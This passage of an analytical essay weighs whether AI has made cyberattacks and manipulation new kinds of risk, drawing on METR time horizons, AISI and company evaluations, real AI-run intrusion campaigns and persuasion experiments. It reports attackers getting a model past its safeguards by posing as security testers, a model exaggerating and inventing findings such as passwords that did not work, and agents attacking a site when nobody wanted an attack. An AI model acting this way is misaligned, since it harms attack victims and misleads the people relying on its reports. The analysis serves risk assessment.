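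A count of open flaws can also be misleading. If only ten of the 150 are dangerous and the defenders fix those first, a backlog of 360 is a nuisance. The defence test also depends on whether more of the existing defence would help. In this example it would, so the problem is the expense of hiring enough engineers. It becomes a difference in kind only where defenders can't add repair capacity, for instance because the few people who understood an old system have retired.

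### METR's time horizons

Both examples assume that reliability and output rise smoothly. The best-known evidence on how abilities grow comes from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. The paper attributes the growth in this horizon mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, the two things that matter in the fifty-step task.

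To estimate a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, an agent built on each model then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run by itself. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

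On METR's scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached more than five hours late that year. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its test set had too few hard tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

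The doubling time depends on the start date. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it calculated a doubling every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. With the old tasks, the figures for the two later periods were 165 and 109 days. METR concluded that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

These figures support sudden jumps less than one might expect. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that METR's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon. On the fitted curve, a model's horizon has to grow 25-fold for its success on tasks of a given length to rise from 20% to 80%. That is between four and five doublings, which take about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 131 days and 14 months if it doubles every 89 days. Even 14 months is not a sudden change, though it is a short time for a government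 to write a law.

An average over many tasks can hide sharper changes on individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An agent may well go from always failing a particular task to always succeeding at it faster than the average suggests. The fifty-step calculation also does not explain the curve. A constant chance of failure per minute would make the 50% horizon about three times the 80% horizon, but it is about five times as long. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematics puzzles, treats the curve as a convenient summary rather than a description of how a model solves problems.

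Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the measure's 50% success rate is a low bar and that success at software tasks is little evidence of ability at anything else. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR concedes much of this, including that its tasks are tidier than real work and that its testers lack the background an employee would have. In the January set, only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more had times measured from people doing them, and the rest were estimates. *How to game the METR plot* points out that so few tasks fell in some of the important ranges that a developer could raise its score by training on cybersecurity contests.

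In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, so part of the early growth looks more dramatic than it was. They do not dispute the exponential trend.

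The evidence hardest to reconcile with METR's numbers comes from AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used OpenAI and Google data on tasks done by their own staff. Models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while estimates based on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times longer. Some of the gap arises because staff do familiar work much faster than the newcomers METR uses for comparison, but Naam argues that this cannot explain all of it. OpenAI's figures look better when a lower success rate is accepted. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, though very unevenly across types of work.

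Both sets of numbers show rapid improvement. In judging what becomes possible, Naam's lower figures matter most for users who need reliability, such as a company deciding whether to hand over its accounts. The 50% line is more relevant to an attacker who can tolerate failing half the time.

Ability is also growing unevenly across fields. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train a model on millions of checked attempts. Breaking into a system resembles those fields because it is clear whether an attempt worked. It is much harder to check whether a conversation changed somebody's mind for the worse. The evidence for fast growth should therefore apply better to cyberattacks than to manipulation.

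### How far anyone can see a jump coming

Forecasters have erred in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that much larger training runs might raise the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025. It had reached a little over two hours on the scale METR then used, and Greenblatt concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra already considered this much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6's horizon had been estimated at about 12 hours, though with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

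These errors in predicting the speed of a trend can cause larger errors in predicting its effects. A forecaster who expects 97% reliability per step in the fifty-step task will predict that the agent succeeds 22% of the time. If its reliability turns out to be 99%, it will succeed 60% of the time. Predicting the backlog also requires knowing how many flaws the defenders can fix, which no test of an AI model measures. The consequences of a trend in ability can therefore be hard to predict even when the trend is smooth and well understood.

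Some jumps also look sudden only from outside. On public models alone, Mythos could look like a single leap in an otherwise steady trend, but Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI) that the trend is a general acceleration once the models Anthropic had kept internal are included. In November 2026, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR reported that the company's AI development was moving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this acceleration because Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complains that METR's report "is missing too much".

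Developers release models a few times a year, so even steady progress reaches everyone else in steps. For example, a developer may watch a model's abilities improve over months, while a bank's security team faces all of that improvement on the day the model is released.

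## Cyberattacks with AI help and cyberattacks run by AI

Premise 3 is that each of the three areas has passed one of the five tests or soon will. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because there are both test scores and real break-ins to study, but it covers two different activities. In one, a person carries out the attack and a model helps, for example by explaining an error message or making a fraudulent email more convincing. In the other, a person names a target and agents carry out most of the attack. The relevant measure for AI help is uplift. For AI-run attacks, it is more useful to ask what the person still has to do, because someone who only picks targets and reads the results may not need to know how to break into anything.

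### Where AI changes an attack

Security teams often use a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven stages. The attacker studies the target, prepares tools, delivers them, exploits a flaw to get in, installs something that keeps the way in open, controls it from outside, and then does what the attack was for, such as copying files. AI changes some of these stages much more than others:

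| Part of the attack | What held attackers back | What AI mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Hours of reading for each organisation | Scale, because agents can study many targets at once |
| Finding flaws and preparing tools | Months of work by rare experts | Cost and required skill |
| Delivering the attack, often by deceiving an employee | Time and fluent writing | Cost and scale |
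| Getting in and staying in | A skilled person reacting to each obstacle | Speed and required skill |
| Taking or damaging data | People sorting through what they stole | Speed |

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger is that AI will sharply cut the cost of the stages of an attack that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill. As an invented example, suppose an attack costs $50,000, of which $40,000 goes on finding a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could repair it. If AI makes everything else free, the attack still costs $40,000. If AI instead cuts the cost of finding the zero-day to $4,000, the attack costs $14,000, and many more people can afford it.

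A Google DeepMind team analyzed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to decide which stages of an attack to test. They gave an early-2025 model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 50 hacking challenges. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. The team concluded that AI was mostly adding speed and scale to attacks and had not yet brought a breakthrough in ability. They also criticized most tests for focusing on exploiting flaws and neglecting reconnaissance and staying hidden, where models showed a lot of promise. Their conclusion about ability is now out of date, but the criticism still applies to much of the testing.

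### Google's threshold and OpenAI's two

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a policy that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Yet the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls it challenging to set thresholds for these threats. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one threshold for cyber misuse, while OpenAI has two.

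| Threshold | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human intervention, find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them; or, given only a broad goal, devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets |

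A "hardened" target is one whose owners have taken serious trouble to protect it.

Google defines its level by the resulting harm, whether or not the model acts autonomously, so a model could reach it by giving modest help to a great many attackers. OpenAI's Critical level depends on what the model can do by itself, no matter how many people would misuse it. A model could therefore reach either level without reaching the other.

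OpenAI has also described its High level in two ways. Under the framework, a model qualifies if it can automate attacks or the discovery of flaws. OpenAI's December 2025 post *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* says a model also qualifies if it can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. This second criterion tests for uplift and is probably easier to meet.

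The harms OpenAI attaches to its levels match the tests for a difference in kind fairly well. At High, the company worries about a growing volume of existing attacks, which is a difference of amount. At Critical, it worries that someone acting alone could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. That would pass the actor test, and perhaps the outcome test.

### What the evaluations found

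In a capture-the-flag challenge, the contestant has to break into a deliberately flawed system to read a hidden piece of text, the flag. The scores of OpenAI's models on such challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company then began planning as though every new model might reach the level of cybersecurity capability it calls High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. These scores are weak evidence of how models would perform in real attacks, because each challenge tests one skill in isolation and the contestant knows there is something to find.

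The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, was the first to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

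The network exercise is a real example of the threshold effect in the fifty-step task. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. Six more steps is a gradual improvement, but an intruder who takes over a network gains much more than one who gets halfway through it. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the exercise in six of ten attempts. It also completed AISI's second network, which the earlier version had failed to do, in three of ten.

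AISI tracks the trend with a time horizon like METR's, but at 80% success instead of 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months, or grew nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend, partly because its test had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

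According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees cyber skill increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Developers would therefore struggle to leave it out of their models.

### Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level.

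OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. OpenAI also reports that, in tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

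This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit new flaws in well-protected software. It is weaker evidence that Astra can find zero-days in "many" critical systems, as the threshold requires, because the expert assessments that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. The rating therefore rests partly on OpenAI's judgment about how far those results generalise. Erring on the side of caution is sensible when deciding on safeguards.

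The framework of April 2025 told OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, with the rating still undecided, the company paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It later released the model with these conditions:

- A small group of testers got access for advanced cybersecurity work first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
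- Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk face a broader range of refusals.
- Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety document published with the model, describes two further safeguards. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of the model, and the model must pass an alignment test before staff can use it.

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, so preventing misuse depends heavily on monitoring and limits on access.

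### What people still did in real attacks

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes how the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded with a handful. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

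People chose the targets and got Claude to take part by posing as employees of security firms testing defences. They also decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper, and what to take. In one sequence the agents worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. People also had to check the results, because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work.

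Anthropic called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* reports that independent security researchers disputed how unprecedented it was. Much in Anthropic's own account supports the sceptics, since most targets were not breached and the attackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools. The 80 to 90% figure is also an estimate by the company that sells the model.

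Between December 2025 and January 2026, attackers used Claude to take about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government networks. *Whom will the militarization of AI serve?* (Esen, 2026), a newspaper column, reports that they needed neither complex malware nor zero-days, and that the model helped them move through the networks. People had to get past Claude's safeguards and keep directing it with prompts. This one breach can't prove Esen's conclusion that clever prompting has replaced deep technical expertise, because the amount stolen depends on how well the agencies protected their data as well as on the attackers' skill.

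Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents evidence that is harder to dismiss. Its main case is a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence. AI agents researched targets, ran phishing campaigns, carried out parts of the break-ins and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected the group's malware, agents rewrote it until it went undetected. The operation took more than 300,000 national identity records from one government agency in North Africa.

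The people behind it set the direction and otherwise stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. In most of the operations in the report, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen, but they approved far fewer individual steps than the Chinese group had a year earlier.

The same report covers much smaller attackers. A criminal affiliated with the ShinyHunters group broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work. A lone French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw and got into at least four websites with it. Anthropic warns that it chose its most notable cases and that they are not typical, so they can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are.

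In early September 2026, Google's threat researchers had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). By 16 November, they had found a server running a set of agents that looked for software flaws and attacked them, both without human involvement. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A person had therefore built the system and probably decided what kind of victim it should look for. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google still distinguished this from an attack that runs by itself at every stage.

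### Old methods, cheaper models and empty networks

Sceptics can fairly say that most of these attacks used old methods. In Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat researchers, says of the November findings that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a much larger scale, not necessarily using new methods. Criminals still rely on stolen passwords and systems that nobody has updated.

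This counts heavily against the idea that AI has created new outcomes. It matters less for the actor test, because colour printers let more people forge banknotes without changing what a forged banknote was. Not every flaw that attackers exploited was old. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports the first confirmed case, in May, of criminals using AI to build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. They planned to use it on a mass scale, but their own mistakes probably spoiled the plan. The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as moving to "industrial-scale" use of AI. The two reports are compatible, because attackers can use AI on a large scale and still produce many faulty attacks.

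Another objection is that smaller or older models can find the same flaws, so frontier models are not special. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic found no use of its strongest class of models in any of the cyber operations it reported, and the system on the server that Google discovered ran partly on locally hosted models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives AISI's estimate that models anyone can download trail closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025.

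If so, keeping the newest model away from criminals delays them by only a few months. That is a serious problem for a policy based on controlling access, but the risk is still new, because even a model four months behind the frontier is very new compared with the tools of 2021. Finding a flaw is also only one part of an attack, and a cheap model that spots the same bug as Mythos Preview may still fail partway through a network. AISI's comparison covers progress up to February 2026, and AISI cautioned that it does not predict whether open models will repeat the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

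The test networks are easier to criticise. AISI's had no active defenders or defensive software, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, so six successes in ten is not an estimate of the chance of taking over a real bank. Real campaigns provide part of the missing evidence, because the Chinese and Russian groups did get into working organisations. However, those groups had experienced people behind them, and Anthropic could not rerun the attacks without AI to see how much it had helped.

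Alarms may matter a good deal, because the automated tools that Google saw in November leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code, which makes them easier to catch. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes Google's researchers as saying that the tools "trade stealth for velocity". The researchers expect the tools to improve.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

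Defenders can use the same models and have some advantages, such as being able to examine their own code before anyone else sees it and get legal access to the best systems early, as with Astra. OpenAI's Aardvark, an agent that searches code for flaws and proposes repairs, had found previously unknown flaws in open-source software by December 2025. Attackers have to pay for powerful models or steal access to them, and Google's researchers consider the expense one of the main barriers.

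For a model that reaches its cyber threshold, Google's policy is to recommend protecting the weights against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states, though Google accepts that states might want such a model. It reasons that automated defence and "social adaptation" could limit the damage if the weights leaked, so the benefits of stricter security would probably not outweigh the harm to innovation. For a model that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers, it recommends exceptional security despite that harm.

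The argument is reasonable if defenders adapt quickly. A thief can start using stolen weights the same day, but a hospital may need a year to replace a vulnerable system. Google's reasoning is therefore much more convincing about the long run than about the months just after a leak.

Timing matters with software updates because an update repairs a flaw but also lets attackers see where the flaw was. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of companies still lack a new update after a day, 50% after a week and 20% after a month. Attackers who need a month to work out an attack can use it on 20% of companies. If AI cuts that to a day, they can use it on 80%, with no change in the flaw or in how quickly companies update. The system that Google found in November did this kind of work, continuously comparing software before and after updates.

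AI can write the fix faster too, but somebody still has to test and install it. Attackers would lose most of their advantage against companies that can install updates within hours. But factory equipment may go years between updates, and some old systems no longer receive any.

Anthropic sees a second shift in the Russian group's self-repairing malware. Security products often recognise malware by its known features, so each new detection used to slow attackers down. If agents can rewrite the malware faster than defenders can recognise it, the burden shifts to the defenders. Anthropic says this is true "at least in theory", and only for fixed detections of this sort. Products that look for suspicious behaviour, such as an account suddenly copying every mailbox, do not rely on the malware being already known.

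In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about frontier models. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that these models will transform both attack and defence, and says, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies recommend limiting access, updating software faster, replacing unsupported systems, strengthening logins and rehearsing for incidents, and note that "these actions are not new".

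This alarm is more compatible with the sceptics' view than it seems. Hultquist and the agencies agree that speed and scale have changed, and Hultquist wants defenders to adopt agents because manual effort will not keep up. But the agencies' advice implies that they think the old defences still work.

### Cyber risk on the five tests

Cyber risk does not pass the outcome test so far. States and criminals were stealing secrets, extorting companies and shutting down hospitals long before 2021. The NotPetya malware of 2017, made without help from a language model, did more than $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. In the future, an attacker who used a model like Astra to break into many hardened systems at once might do something that nobody could do before.

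The Russian group's attack doesn't pass the repair test for a new kind of risk either. The 300,000 people whose identity records the group took cannot get them back, but this was also true for the more than 21 million people whose records hackers stole from the US government's personnel office in a breach discovered in 2015.

Most of these attacks fail the choice test because a person wanted the break-in and chose the victim, even if an agent chose every command. Google's November case comes closer to passing. If the operator only named a type of website and the agents picked the victims, the operator chose each break-in only in a weak sense, though breaking into websites was still the operator's whole purpose. Clearer candidates for passing are agents that attack systems when nobody wanted an attack, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

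Cyber risk comes closer to passing the defence test, but still fails it. Some defences have clearly weakened, especially updating software on a slow schedule and recognising known malware. But existing defences together still stop or expose many attacks, and using them more widely would help. The exception is equipment that its owners can neither update nor isolate. If attackers learn to run stealthy, automated campaigns against well-defended networks, cyber risk could pass this test fairly quickly.

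Cyber risk does pass the actor test. In November 2026, the FBI warned that ARTEX, a free tool built on language models, lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. Anthropic judged that lone operators had sustained campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Both claims rest on investigators' judgment rather than on experiments. Small groups could also break into major companies without AI. In 2022, Lapsus$, a gang that included teenagers, got into Microsoft and Nvidia, relying heavily on stolen logins and on tricking or bribing employees.

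Such groups lacked the labour to research new flaws around the clock or to attack dozens of victims at once. In another of Anthropic's cases, a small Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates had agents search network equipment for flaws, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. They were not beginners, since one had interned at a security company, but research on that scale used to require a state or a well-funded company.

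## Persuasion, manipulation and influence on a large scale

Unlike breaking into someone else's network, trying to change people's minds is usually legitimate. Doctors, advertisers, politicians and friends all do it. Anyone assessing whether AI has made manipulation a new kind of risk must therefore first distinguish it from ordinary persuasion. This is difficult because most of the large experiments measure persuasion.

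### What counts as manipulation

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot whether to move their savings into a risky new fund the bank wants to sell. The chatbot could explain the fees, the past losses and the honest case for taking the risk, which would be rational persuasion. It could invent a record of steady gains, which would be deception. It could freeze the account until the customer agreed, which would be coercion, because it takes options away instead of changing what the customer thinks of them. Or it could notice that the customer is anxious about money and mention that thousands of people have already switched, that the offer closes tonight and that parents who wait often regret it. Even if all of this were true and the customer could still refuse, it would be manipulation, because it works by making the customer too worried to weigh the decision.

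Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that it is hidden influence, in which the manipulator covertly exploits weak points in how another person makes decisions. This definition fits online advertising well but guilt trips poorly, because people often know when someone is trying to make them feel guilty. Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to induce a "faulty mental state", such as fear out of proportion to the danger, whether or not the attempt is hidden. The disagreement matters for chatbots that disclose that they are AI and have something to sell. Disclosure removes some of the secrecy, but a chatbot could still manipulate people in Noggle's sense by exaggerating their fears.

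Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues, in a 2024 paper led by Google DeepMind, divided persuasive AI into systems that rely on facts and sound reasons and those that exploit biases or misrepresent information. They wanted developers to look for the mechanisms of manipulation as well as its results. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues based a test on this work in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They treat deception as a special case of manipulation. In their view, every attempt to manipulate does "process harm", because it disrespects the target's ability to decide, and an attempt that works and leaves the target worse off also does "outcome harm". The EU's AI Act is narrower, since it bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

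The companies now work from three definitions, found in Google's safety framework, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025), and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

| Definition | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Google's threshold | A model that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, through conversation, adding expected harm at a severe scale |
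| EU code | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting |
| OpenAI's category | Strategic distortion of behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns |

Google's threshold concerns a model's interactions with the person talking to it. OpenAI's wording centres on campaigns, so it would cover an operation that used a model to write ten thousand posts, even if none of the targets spoke to the model.

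### OpenAI and Google move in opposite directions

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity. In August 2024, persuasion was the only category in which the company rated its GPT-4o model above "low". In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would instead handle the risk through its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into influence operations. Persuasion probably didn't meet OpenAI's new criterion that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, since opinions tend to change slowly and can change back.

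Google, by contrast, announced its manipulation threshold in September 2025, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). It presented the threshold as a way to apply its research on the mechanisms of manipulation. Google describes the research as nascent and the threshold as exploratory.

OpenAI brought manipulation back into its documents with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its obligations under Californian law and the EU code. The code names manipulation as a risk to assess, so OpenAI probably restored it more because of regulation than because it changed its mind. OpenAI gives cyberattacks, CBRN risks and loss of control three tiers of severity each, but gives manipulation none. It argues that measures such as monitoring after release suit risks like influence operations better than tests before release do.

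That is a good argument for influence operations, because the damage depends on who runs the accounts, how many there are and whom they reach, and a developer cannot learn any of that by testing a model. But monitoring starts only once people are using the model, and it works only on models that a company hosts itself. It also suits private conversations less well than campaigns, because an experiment can measure, before the model goes on sale, how far a conversation shifts somebody's choices. Google's approach is better for private conversations if the experiments are good enough.

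### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of political persuasion by chatbots appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 UK adults discuss political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The team varied the models and their instructions to see what mattered:

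| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models only) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

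In the *Science* study, a profile added very little to persuasiveness (last row), although many people had expected personal data to be the main danger. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasoning, which is that tailoring used to be limited by the work of profiling people and writing a message for each of them, and language models could do both. In the *Science* study, conversation helped more, and was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The advantage of conversation is not quite settled either, since *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

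The third row matters most for the actor test. Picking the best of a dozen drafts made an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, small enough to run on a good laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Companies can refuse to run political campaigns on their own models, but they can't stop anyone from using this method on a personal computer.

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, but telling the March 2025 GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with every setting tuned for persuasion would move opinion by about 16 points, or 26 among people who started out opposed, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims were probably a by-product, because when the team told one model to make things up, it made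 more false claims but did not persuade more people. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, senior author David Rand says a model starts "grasping at straws" when it has run out of accurate evidence.

A companion study in *Nature*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested persuasion during election campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated the candidates and then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the average effect at two to three points out of 100 in favour of the chatbot's candidate, more than a typical political advertisement achieves. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

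The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections with about 1,500 and 2,100 people. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports shifts of up to ten points among opposition supporters, and quotes Rand as saying that roughly one respondent in ten switched their stated vote. A smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs found the largest effect, which suggests that people are easier to persuade on subjects they have thought less about. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, and the effects might be larger or smaller if they did not know.

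### Against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders as well as ordinary members of the public. The experts were debaters (including four world champions), canvassers from a UK fundraising firm and the winners of a persuasion tournament. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

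Compared with a neutral chat about something else, AI moved opinion by about 13 points, elite debaters by 8, canvassers by 7 and ordinary people by 5. None of the 275 people tested in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as AI's average. The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, though the debaters' own improvement was too small to rule out chance.

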